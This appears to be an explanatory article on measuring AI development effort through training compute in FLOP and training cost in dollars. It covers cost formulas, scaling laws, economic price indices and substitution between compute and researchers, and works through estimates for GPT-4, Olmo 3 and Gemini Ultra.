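# Training cost in dollars and training compute in FLOP as measures of AI development effort

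## What a FLOP count and a dollar figure each record

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models by using specialised chips to adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training a frontier model, one of the largest of its day, can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers, investors and governments want to know how much effort goes into such models, partly because models trained with more computation have tended to perform better.

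Training compute and training cost are two common measures of AI development effort. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, performed in training a model, and training cost is the money spent on that training. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to use FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Companies budget in dollars. A short formula links the two measures, but they grow at different rates and sometimes move in opposite directions, because the amount of arithmetic that a dollar buys keeps changing.

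The notation holds one trap. FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres travelled. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip.

### Estimating training FLOP

There are two ways to estimate the total, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out both; Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware. The first way starts from the model. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token the chips multiply by each parameter once and add the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. So each parameter accounts for about 6 FLOP per token:

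training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Repeated tokens count toward the FLOP total each time the run processes them. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, only the parameters in that part count.

The second way starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the workload achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because not every calculation divides neatly among the chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed 30% utilisation,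 the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is one of the few developers that publish enough to try both methods on one model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters whose main training phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. That phase used 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35, or some 980,000 chip-hours. Multiplying this by the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the 41% utilisation that the developers report, the second method gives 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP, a third more. Most of the gap comes from lost time. The 41% applies when the software is running at full speed, but the 44.5 days include crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble, and utilisation over the whole period was nearer 30%. The European guidelines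 accept either method within a 30% margin of error, and the two estimates differ by about that much even for this run, which has unusually good records.

Two totals can also differ because they cover different things. Epoch AI counts pre-training, the long first phase on general text, and records later fine-tuning in a separate column. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Chips work faster on numbers stored in 8 bits than in 16 or 32, at some loss of precision, but Epoch AI counts a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one.

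### From FLOP to dollars

Turn the hardware method around and it gives the chip-hours that a known amount of FLOP requires. Multiply those by an hourly price and the result is a cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the identity in this form:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

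A hypothetical training run uses 10^26 FLOP on chips with the H100's peak speed, at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Each chip performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 80 million chip-hours and costs about $160 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 33 days.

Two dollars an hour is a round figure, and low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The table changes one term of the hypothetical training run at a time.

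| Change | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 million | $160 million |
| FLOP doubles | 160 million | $321 million |
| Utilisation falls to 15% | 187 million | $374 million |
| Utilisation rises to 50% | 56 million | $112 million |
| Peak speed rises to 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit numbers) | 52 million | $105 million |
| Price falls to $1.50 | 80 million | $120 million |
| Price rises to $2.74 | 80 million | $220 million |
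| Price rises to $3.53 | 80 million | $283 million |

Only the doubling in the second row changes the FLOP count. The other rows change the cost of the same arithmetic, and the changes compound. Denain and Wu, who estimate costs for Chinese developers, allow utilisation to range from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3.00. At the two extremes, the invented run costs $120 million or $562 million. They assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the chips spend much of their time generating text for scoring. An operation in that stage therefore costs more than one in pre-training, so a developer's bill will rise faster than its FLOP count if it moves effort into reinforcement learning.

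In practice, a chip's hourly price and its speed do not vary independently. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the invented run would need about 254 million hours on it at the same utilisation. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an A100 would have to rent for about 63 cents an hour for the run to cost the same. Combining one year's chip price with another year's chip speed can easily give a badly wrong answer.

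For Olmo 3, the identity underestimates the cost when the FLOP figure covers only the main phase. With 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, 41% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it gives $1.45 million. Ettinger and colleagues report $2.75 million, which is 1,024 chips for about 56 days at the same price. The higher figure includes lost time, two further stages of pre-training, repeated evaluation, and nine days of fine-tuning in which the team tried several settings side by side. It also counts all 1,024 chips from the first day, although the main phase began on half of them.

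### Growth rates

Three of the terms in the identity combine into one quantity, the FLOP that a dollar buys:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 / price per chip-hour

For the invented run this is about 6.2 × 10^17. Cost is then simply FLOP divided by FLOP per dollar. Write that out for two different years, divide the later line by the earlier one, and the growth version follows:

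growth factor of cost = growth factor of FLOP / growth factor of FLOP per dollar

Suppose training FLOP grows fourfold a year, while a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year as the year before. Cost then grows by a factor of 4 / 1.4, or about 2.9, each year. After five years, the largest run uses 1,024 times as many FLOP and costs about 190 times as much. A reader who sees only the FLOP count will therefore think effort has grown much faster than a reader who sees only the cost.

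Training FLOP and cost can also move in opposite directions. If FLOP rises by 20% while FLOP per dollar rises by 50%, cost falls by 20%. If a chip shortage raises chip rental prices by 25% and a developer uses 10% fewer FLOP, cost rises by about 12%.

The relation holds exactly for a single run but only approximately for published trends, because researchers fit each trend to whichever models have the necessary data. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with a related calculation in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They found that the cost of the hardware consumed in training grew 2.4 times a year and that training times grew 1.2 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that the price of the clusters themselves doubled each year, but their direct estimate was 2.5 times a year. They attributed the discrepancy to the different models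 in each sample.

### Five dollar figures for one run

"It cost $160 million to train" can mean several things, and most confusion about training costs comes from mixing up these meanings. We can calculate all five of the usual figures for the hypothetical run by adding a few more assumptions.

Acquisition cost is the up-front price of the hardware used to train the model. If each of the 100,000 chips costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the developer needs $4 billion. This sum keeps most organisations out of the field, but the hardware remains useful after the run.

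Amortised cost is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, usually with energy added. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones arrive. At that rate, 33 days on new hardware use up nearly 3% of the $4 billion, or a little under $120 million, and electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds perhaps $7 million. Amortised cost is usually far lower than acquisition cost. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire and that the amortised cost was $40 million.

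Cloud-rental cost is chip-hours multiplied by a market rental price, which is the $160 million in the identity. It needs the least information, but it tends to overstate the cost for the biggest developers, who own their chips or negotiate private rates. In the comparison by Cottier and colleagues, it was about twice the amortised figure on average. Using a low internal price can instead understate the cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that Google may pay less per hour for the chips it designs, but it first had to pay to design several generations of them.

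Total R&D compute cost covers all the computing used to develop models: final runs, experiments, failed and unreleased runs, and synthetic data. For a single model, Cottier and colleagues put it at 1.2 to 4 times the cost of the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the invented run's $160 million would become about $350 million. Some authors use the term for everything a company spends on such computing in a year, which gives larger multiples because it includes more.

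Total R&D cost including staff adds the pay of researchers, engineers and managers. If 500 people work on the model for a year at $330,000 each, the median compensation in the same paper, the total passes $500 million. Cottier and colleagues still exclude operations staff, data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data from this measure.

So the same training run can have a cost of about $125 million, $160 million, $350 million, $500 million or $4 billion, and all of these figures are correct. Comparing the price of one company's cluster with another company's rental bill would show a twenty-five-fold difference between two identical efforts.

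### Who publishes the numbers

Epoch AI publishes FLOP estimates for hundreds of models and dollar estimates for far fewer. Stanford's AI Index includes some of the dollar estimates, and a few open developers release their own chip-hours. Developers of closed models seldom disclose parameters, tokens or hardware, so outsiders have to estimate both measures, often from the same limited evidence. Epoch AI bases its FLOP count for GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and places it in a class of estimates that it trusts only to within a factor of about 31 either way. Cottier and colleagues give their amortised costs a range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure. That range looks too narrow for GPT-4, since its cost estimate depends on the same secondhand reports.

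### Three meanings of effort

The choice of measure depends on what "effort" means. If it means the computation performed, FLOP is the natural unit. If it means the resources given up (the chips, electricity and working time that could have gone to something else), dollars measure it, though imperfectly. Effort can also mean the size of the whole research programme, including everything a developer tried before it knew which run to launch.

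Suppose a second developer repeats the invented run two years later, when a dollar buys twice as much FLOP. The run still takes 10^26 FLOP, but its cost has halved to $80 million. If the second developer has read how the first one did it, its whole programme may shrink by far more than half, because it can skip most of the experiments. That saving could be large, since final runs took less than a quarter of the R&D compute spending at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Olmo 3 is a smaller example of how earlier experiments can shorten later work. Its developers worked out their methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied them to the large one. The $2.75 million does not include the earlier work.

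The share of computing that goes to research experiments depends on whether it is measured in dollars or FLOP. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A company that splits its computing budget evenly between experiments and final runs will therefore probably perform most of its FLOP in the final runs.

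## What economic theory and scaling laws say should be counted

Machine-learning research gives a reason to count FLOP, and the economics of innovation gives a reason to count spending, adjusted for price changes. They differ mainly because the former explains how good a single model will be, while the latter explains how fast a laboratory finds better ways to build models.

### Scaling laws and the single run

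A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data or its training compute grows. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing the network's depth or width made little difference within a wide range.

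The curve is a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives it in this form:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. The floor is the loss that would remain however much compute the run used. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor forms a straight line with slope −α. The same form works with parameters or data in place of compute. The exponent α is usually small. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues found exponents of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. At those values, multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by about 16%, and multiplying the data by ten cuts it by about 20%.

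The scaling-law formula has no price term. If two laboratories use the same method and the same 10^25 FLOP, they should reach the same loss, even if one paid three times as much per chip-hour. For one run with a fixed method, FLOP is the causal input, and price matters only because it limits how many FLOP the laboratory can afford.

Even in scaling laws, total training compute (C) is not quite enough, because the same FLOP can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A law that uses only C describes runs that divide their compute well between model size and training tokens. Researchers also disagree about what belongs in C. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the 2020 results from Kaplan's team with Chinchilla, an influential 2022 study of how best to divide compute. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and word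 positions, whereas the Chinchilla team included them.

The larger limitation is that a scaling law assumes a fixed training method. Its slope differs between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, not a theorem. Better algorithms and data shift the whole curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It also collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability shrinks. For pre-training, these range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to threefold a year, and the highest estimate for the whole development process is tenfold. At any of these rates, a developer could use the same FLOP as last year and get a better model. The Chinese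 developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Finding better methods also uses compute. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and validate. The FLOP count of a final training run doesn't include that compute. Adding up the FLOP of every experiment would help, but no scaling law relates that sum to a loss, and it would still leave out the researchers' labor.

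### Spending divided by a wage

Economists who study innovation face the same problem in other industries. In their standard accounting, the growth rate of a technology equals research productivity multiplied by research effort, so they need to measure effort as a quantity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, do this by dividing R&D spending by the average wage of highly educated workers:

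effective researchers = R&D spending / wage

Headcount overstates the increase in a growing laboratory's effort if the laboratory has to hire less able people at lower pay. Spending avoids this problem because it reflects the lower pay, and it also covers equipment and materials.

Their best-known case is the computer chip. They added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. By 2014 this measure of effort was 18 times its 1971 level. The number of transistors on a chip had kept growing at about 35% a year, so a unit of effort produced about one eighteenth as much proportional progress in 2014 as in 1971. With other reasonable choices about which industry spending to include, effort rose to between 8 and 26 times its 1971 level.

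Raw dollars would have given a misleading answer, because wages and research budgets both rise as an economy becomes more productive. If a constant number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant rate, their cost would still rise every year, and dividing progress by dollars would wrongly suggest that research was becoming less productive.

When researchers are the only input, dividing research spending by their wage gives the exact quantity of research. Bloom and colleagues argue that the method still works when laboratories also buy equipment, because it converts the whole budget into the number of researchers it could have hired. That unit suits their test of whether a constant population can sustain constant growth.

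Dividing research spending by wages to get a number of "effective researchers" works badly for an AI laboratory that spends most of its budget on chips. Suppose the laboratory spends $100 million on computing in each of two years, and the price of computing halves between them. It gets twice as much computing in the second year, but the number of "effective researchers" stays the same if wages are unchanged and falls if wages rise. The extra experiments then appear in the accounts as higher research productivity, as though ideas had become easier to find.

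### A price index for chips and people

A better index has to include both prices. Let K be the quantity of computing a laboratory buys and r its price. Let L be the number of researchers and w their annual pay. The budget is B = rK + wL. A common assumption in economics, the Cobb-Douglas form, combines the two inputs like this:

effort = K^s × L^(1−s)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1. A 1% increase in compute raises effort by s%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by (1 − s)%.

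A laboratory that wants the most effort for its money will adjust its purchases until the last dollar spent on computing adds as much as the last dollar spent on pay. The last dollar of computing adds s × effort / rK. The last dollar of pay adds (1−s) × effort / wL. Setting these equal gives rK / wL = s / (1−s), which means that computing takes exactly the share s of the budget:

K = sB / r and L = (1−s)B / w

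Substituting these quantities into the formula for effort gives:

effort = constant × B / (r^s × w^(1−s))

The term r^s × w^(1−s) is the price index, so real effort is spending divided by an average of the two input prices, each weighted by its share of the budget. Outsiders cannot observe how much compute contributes to research, but for a cost-minimising laboratory this equals compute's share of the budget, which they can sometimes observe.

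Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result in growth rates without assuming the Cobb-Douglas form. They find that growth in effort equals growth in spending minus growth in input prices, with each input's price growth weighted by its share of the budget. Without the Cobb-Douglas form, these shares can change from year to year, and the index has to use the new ones. If a laboratory misjudges what its inputs are worth, its budget shares reflect its beliefs about their value, so they are still informative but no longer exact.

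A hypothetical laboratory doubles its budget while the price of computing falls by 28% and pay rises by 50%. Computing takes 65% of the budget, and the chips are identical in both years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 million | $200 million | × 2 |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $1.44 | × 0.72 |
| Pay per researcher | $350,000 | $525,000 | × 1.5 |
| Chip-hours bought | 32.5 million | 90.3 million | × 2.8 |
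| Researchers employed | 100 | 133 | × 1.3 |
| Price index | 1.00 | 0.93 | × 0.93 |
| Real effort | 1.00 | 2.15 | × 2.15 |

The index is 0.72^0.65 × 1.5^0.35, or about 0.93, and dividing the doubled budget by it gives 2.15 times as much effort. Dividing by wages alone would have given only 1.33 times as much, and counting FLOP would have given 2.8 times. Raw dollars come close to the index-based figure in this case only because cheaper computing and higher wages nearly cancel out. If a chip shortage had kept the price of computing at $2.00, the same doubled budget would have bought only 1.74 times as much effort.

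Real laboratories publish too little to fill in this table with confidence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assemble rough inputs for OpenAI since late 2022, with computing growing about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and a computing share of about two-thirds. Weighted by those shares, research effort grew a little more than threefold a year. Their computing figure is based on OpenAI's spending, so it probably understates growth in the quantity of computing. If the price of computing fell each year to 0.72 of its previous level, effort grew nearly fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a tripling, partly by using growth in the world's stock of AI chips as a proxy for growth in experimental compute. They note that no ready-made deflator fits AI research, because computing prices fall quickly and wages do not.

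Cunningham and colleagues also separate out a third input, the computing that laboratories use to run AI systems as research assistants, which the two-part budget does not show separately. They found no data on what laboratories spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. When an AI system writes a researcher's code, the expense is counted as computing rather than labour, so a rising computing share may partly reflect AI systems doing work that staff used to do.

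### Can computing replace researchers?

The Cobb-Douglas form makes a strong assumption about how easily a laboratory can swap researchers for computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of computing to researchers by σ%. Under Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1, so the share of the budget spent on each input stays the same when prices change. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and the laboratory spends a larger share of its budget on whichever becomes relatively cheaper, while below 1 they are complements and a larger share goes to whichever becomes relatively more expensive. When σ is 0, the laboratory needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

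A good researcher can design a small experiment that replaces a large one, but somebody eventually has to test the idea on real hardware. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but also that additional thinking could yield considerably more insight from limited compute.

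Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what laboratories actually bought. They assembled 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a commercial database. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of computing they used chip rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips each company was probably using. If laboratories minimise costs, then:

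ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

The slope of a line fitted to the data is therefore an estimate of σ, and it was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Pay had risen greatly relative to the price of computing, and compute per employee had risen even more. On this evidence, computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu measured the research input as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs. They did this because a billion FLOP of experiments was more informative in 2014 than in 2024, when the models that researchers wanted to learn about were much larger. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are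 used in fixed proportions. The shift in spending from pay to computing now has the opposite interpretation, because it happened while near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to pay, as training runs grew faster than computing prices fell.

The estimates for near-frontier experiments stay close to or below zero in every check that Whitfill and Wu report. Those for raw compute are less stable, with most between 1.5 and 2.8 but one at 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, which seems generous, since 0.89 is below 1, the boundary between complements and substitutes. It is also only about one standard error from 1, so their data do not rule out Cobb-Douglas.

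The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu took one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same training compute series on both sides of the second equation, which may account for much of its very close fit to the data. The ratio also looks wrong if "training" means final runs, whose share Denain and Wu found to be under a quarter.

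No better estimate seems to have appeared since. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive and listed nothing newer. Researchers have mostly had to pick an assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experimental compute as the only research input, which would make wages irrelevant to the price index. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves the question of compute bottlenecks to later work. By contrast, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that computing and thinking can probably substitute for each other more easily in AI research than inputs can in most industries.

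An experiment could be more informative than another regression on the same four companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### What complements do to a dollar total

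How much σ matters depends on how long prices keep moving apart. We can rerun the hypothetical laboratory with different values of σ, using the best mix of inputs each time. The right-hand column repeats the same annual changes for five years, which multiplies the budget by 32. It also multiplies pay by an unrealistic 7.6, so the column exaggerates the effect.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effort, one year | Growth in effort, five years |
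|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | × 2.01 | × 11 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | × 2.15 | × 46 |
| 2.58 (the higher estimate) | × 2.33 | × 126 |

The choice hardly matters over one year, but it does over five. If computing and researchers must be used in fixed proportions, 32-fold growth in spending overstates the growth in real effort nearly threefold, because cheap computing cannot make up for expensive researchers and nearly the whole budget ends up going to their pay. If the two are strong substitutes, the same spending growth understates real effort fourfold.

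The table also assumes that the laboratory can buy whatever mix it wants, but often it can't, because hiring is slow or chips are scarce. Suppose the laboratory needs fixed proportions but ends up with 2.8 times the computing and only 1.3 times the researchers, as in the earlier example. Effort rises by a third, and about half of the computing goes unused. The dollar total still doubles, as it would have whichever input the money went to, so it can mislead badly when one input is the bottleneck. This matters even when complementarity isn't extreme. Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks describes a case with σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 30 as long as compute stays fixed.

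The choice of unit can matter even more than σ. Suppose research depends on near-frontier experiments, and frontier training runs use four times as much FLOP each year. The price of one such experiment then rises to 4 × 0.72, or 2.88, times its earlier level. The laboratory's doubled budget buys 17% less effort than the year before with fixed proportions, and 13% less with Cobb-Douglas. With fixed proportions, the laboratory's experiments also use over three times as much FLOP, so the FLOP count is even more misleading than the dollar total.

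That is close to a worst case, because it assumes experiments must grow as fast as the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's formula allows for laboratories that learn from smaller runs, as Olmo 3's developers did. If laboratories are getting better at extrapolating from smaller runs, the price of a useful experiment is rising more slowly than the size of a frontier run, and may be falling.

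## Estimates of what a single training run cost

Most dollar figures for individual models are reconstructions by outsiders. Cottier and colleagues published the most complete one in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They started with 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had a FLOP estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Their main results use 41 of these, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud-rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

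### From a chip's price to the cost of a run

Both methods need the run's chip-hours, which come from the developer's disclosures or from the FLOP count. The cloud-rental method multiplies them by a rental price per chip-hour, which takes some judgement to choose. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with its developer's likely provider (Microsoft for OpenAI, Google Cloud for Google) and looked for a price from shortly before training began. By default they used the rate for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted weeks. Quotes they requested from cloud providers showed that customers can negotiate prices well below public list prices.

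The amortised method starts from the purchase price of a chip and adds the equipment around it:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server. It is the average for three Nvidia chips with available prices for both a single chip and a complete eight-chip server. The factor of 1.23 covers the network between servers, which accounts for about 19% of the cost of a cluster.

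The next step is to work out how much of that value the run used up. The study's depreciation rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after one year a chip keeps 10^(−0.14), or 72%, of its value and loses 28%.

value at start = acquisition cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortised hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

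There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip is losing value when the run begins. Over a full year the chip loses 28% of its value rather than 32%, because the dollar loss per hour shrinks as the chip's value falls, but the difference is small for a run of a few months.

Electricity comes last:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × share of rated power drawn × overhead × chip-hours

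Nvidia's chips draw about 75% of their rated power on average during training, and Google's about 43%. Cooling and power distribution add 10% to this power use in the data centres of the largest technology companies and 25% elsewhere. Across the frontier models, chips account for 44% of the amortised cost on average, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%.

### GPT-4 step by step

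According to widely repeated but unconfirmed reports, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for around 90 days. Training ended in August 2022. With these inputs, the formulas above give results close to the published figures of $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million amortised. The calculation below also assumes that each chip, with its share of the server, has a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts and that electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

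| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 (the A100's own server factor) × 1.23 | about $31,000 |
| Acquisition cost of the cluster | 25,000 chips | about $770 million |
| Value per chip at the start | 1.75 years of depreciation, or × 0.57 | about $17,400 |
| Chip-hours | 25,000 × 90 × 24 | 54 million |
| Hardware value used up | $17,400 × 54 million / 8,760 × 0.32 | about $35 million |
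| Electricity | 54 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | about $3 million |

The cost depends considerably on the age of the chips. On new A100s at the same purchase price, the run would have cost about $64 million.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives a cloud-rental cost of $78,352,034 for GPT-4, using estimates supplied by Epoch AI. The calculation rests on leaked chip counts, so the figure is less precise than its digits suggest. Divided by 54 million chip-hours, it implies a rental price of about $1.45 an hour, compared with about 70 cents under the amortised method. A cloud provider's price also has to cover buildings, staff, idle chips and profit, which the amortised figure leaves out.

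OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, as Stanford HAI also notes. That is above both estimates, but it isn't clear which costs he included. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost rises to $90 million when they add an allowance for experiments, and staff costs would take the total past $100 million, so Altman may well have meant the cost of the whole project.

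### The case for half a billion dollars

There is also an argument that GPT-4 cost far more than any of this. Nobody can buy a 25,000-chip cluster for three months and hand it back, so it may be more realistic to ask how much money a company must spend in order to end up with a frontier model:

cost = purchase price of the hardware + running costs while the model is in development

GPT-4 cost about $500 million in running costs, which here include salaries and electricity. The evidence for this estimate comes mostly from AI companies' spending and investment. OpenAI reportedly projected that in 2022 it would spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other things. Anthropic reportedly told investors that its next model would cost $1 billion to train, using about as much computation as GPT-4. Inflection AI, a smaller competitor, had raised about $1.5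 billion and was building a large cluster.

A rough calculation assumes 25,000 chips at $15,000 each, or $375 million in total. If chips make up 70% of a cluster's price, the whole cluster costs about $535 million. The $800 million estimate is higher because its two overhead factors put the chips at just under half of the cluster's price. These acquisition costs differ by less than a factor of two, but the estimates of GPT-4's cost differ more than tenfold because one includes the whole purchase and the other includes only the value the hardware lost during 90 days.

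Those who prefer the larger figure object particularly to the rental prices. A three-year commitment covers most of a chip's useful life, so it is closer to buying the chip than renting it. At $1.45 an hour, a customer who committed to 25,000 chips for three years would owe about $950 million, however long the training run lasted. The quotes that Cottier and colleagues obtained partly address this objection, since they suggest that large customers can get similar rates on shorter terms. But a few quotes are weak evidence about an order for 25,000 chips, and it's doubtful that anyone could have rented that many for three months at the three-year rate.

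The chips remain useful after the training run, so their purchase price can be divided among their uses. Suppose a developer spends $375 million on chips and uses them for 18 months, with six months of testing, three of training and nine of serving customers. If the price is divided by time, testing and training together account for half of it, or about $188 million, and the training run alone accounts for about $63 million. The $63 million figure lies between the amortised and cloud-rental estimates.

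Dividing the purchase price in this way assumes that the developer will find a use for the chips later. If AI models turn out to be unprofitable, the resale value of AI chips will probably fall too, just when the developer most wants to sell. At the time of purchase, the developer is risking the whole sum. The full purchase price is therefore more useful to an investor, or to a government that wants to know who could afford to enter the field.

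A cluster's purchase price is a poor measure of what a particular model cost, however. If a company trains three models in succession on one cluster, charging each with the full price counts the same chips three times. OpenAI's computing bill for 2022 is also weaker evidence for the $500 million figure than it looks, because it covered everything the company did that year and was probably mostly rent. Epoch AI notes that even in 2024 OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware. A year's rent is different from the purchase price of a cluster, although the two happen to be similar in size here.

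| Figure for GPT-4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| $40 million | How much hardware value and electricity did the final run use up? |
| $78 million | What would the same chip-hours have cost at a long-term rental rate? |
| About $500 million | How much money did somebody have to commit before the model existed? |
| $800 million | What would it have cost to buy the cluster? |

The bottom two rows overlap, and the $500 million estimate could easily be $800 million or more with the higher overhead factors. Someone comparing GPT-4 with another model should use the same row for both models, and it should be one of the top two.

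### Pricing Google's chips

Google trains its models on TPUs, chips it designs itself. It rents them to customers but has never sold them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues had to guess what a TPU costs Google, and they did so in two ways.

The study estimates that a TPU v4, the 2021 version of Google's chip, cost Google about $5,200, which is the geometric mean of a low and a high estimate. The low estimate, about $2,200, starts from the manufacturing cost of a server built around Nvidia's H100, which the study puts at $8,665 per chip. The study scales that cost down for the TPU's lower speed, adjusts for the difference in release dates, and removes the cost of the rest of the server. The result leaves out what Google spent on designing the chip. The high estimate, about $12,100, is what Nvidia would have charged for a chip of the same speed, including a profit that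 Google doesn't pay.

With the overhead factors added, a TPU v4 comes to about $10,400, roughly a third as much as an A100, although its peak speed is nearly 90% of the A100's. The assumed chip price can determine which of two models looks more expensive. Google's Gemini Ultra, from late 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.5 times as many as GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | $40 million | $30 million |
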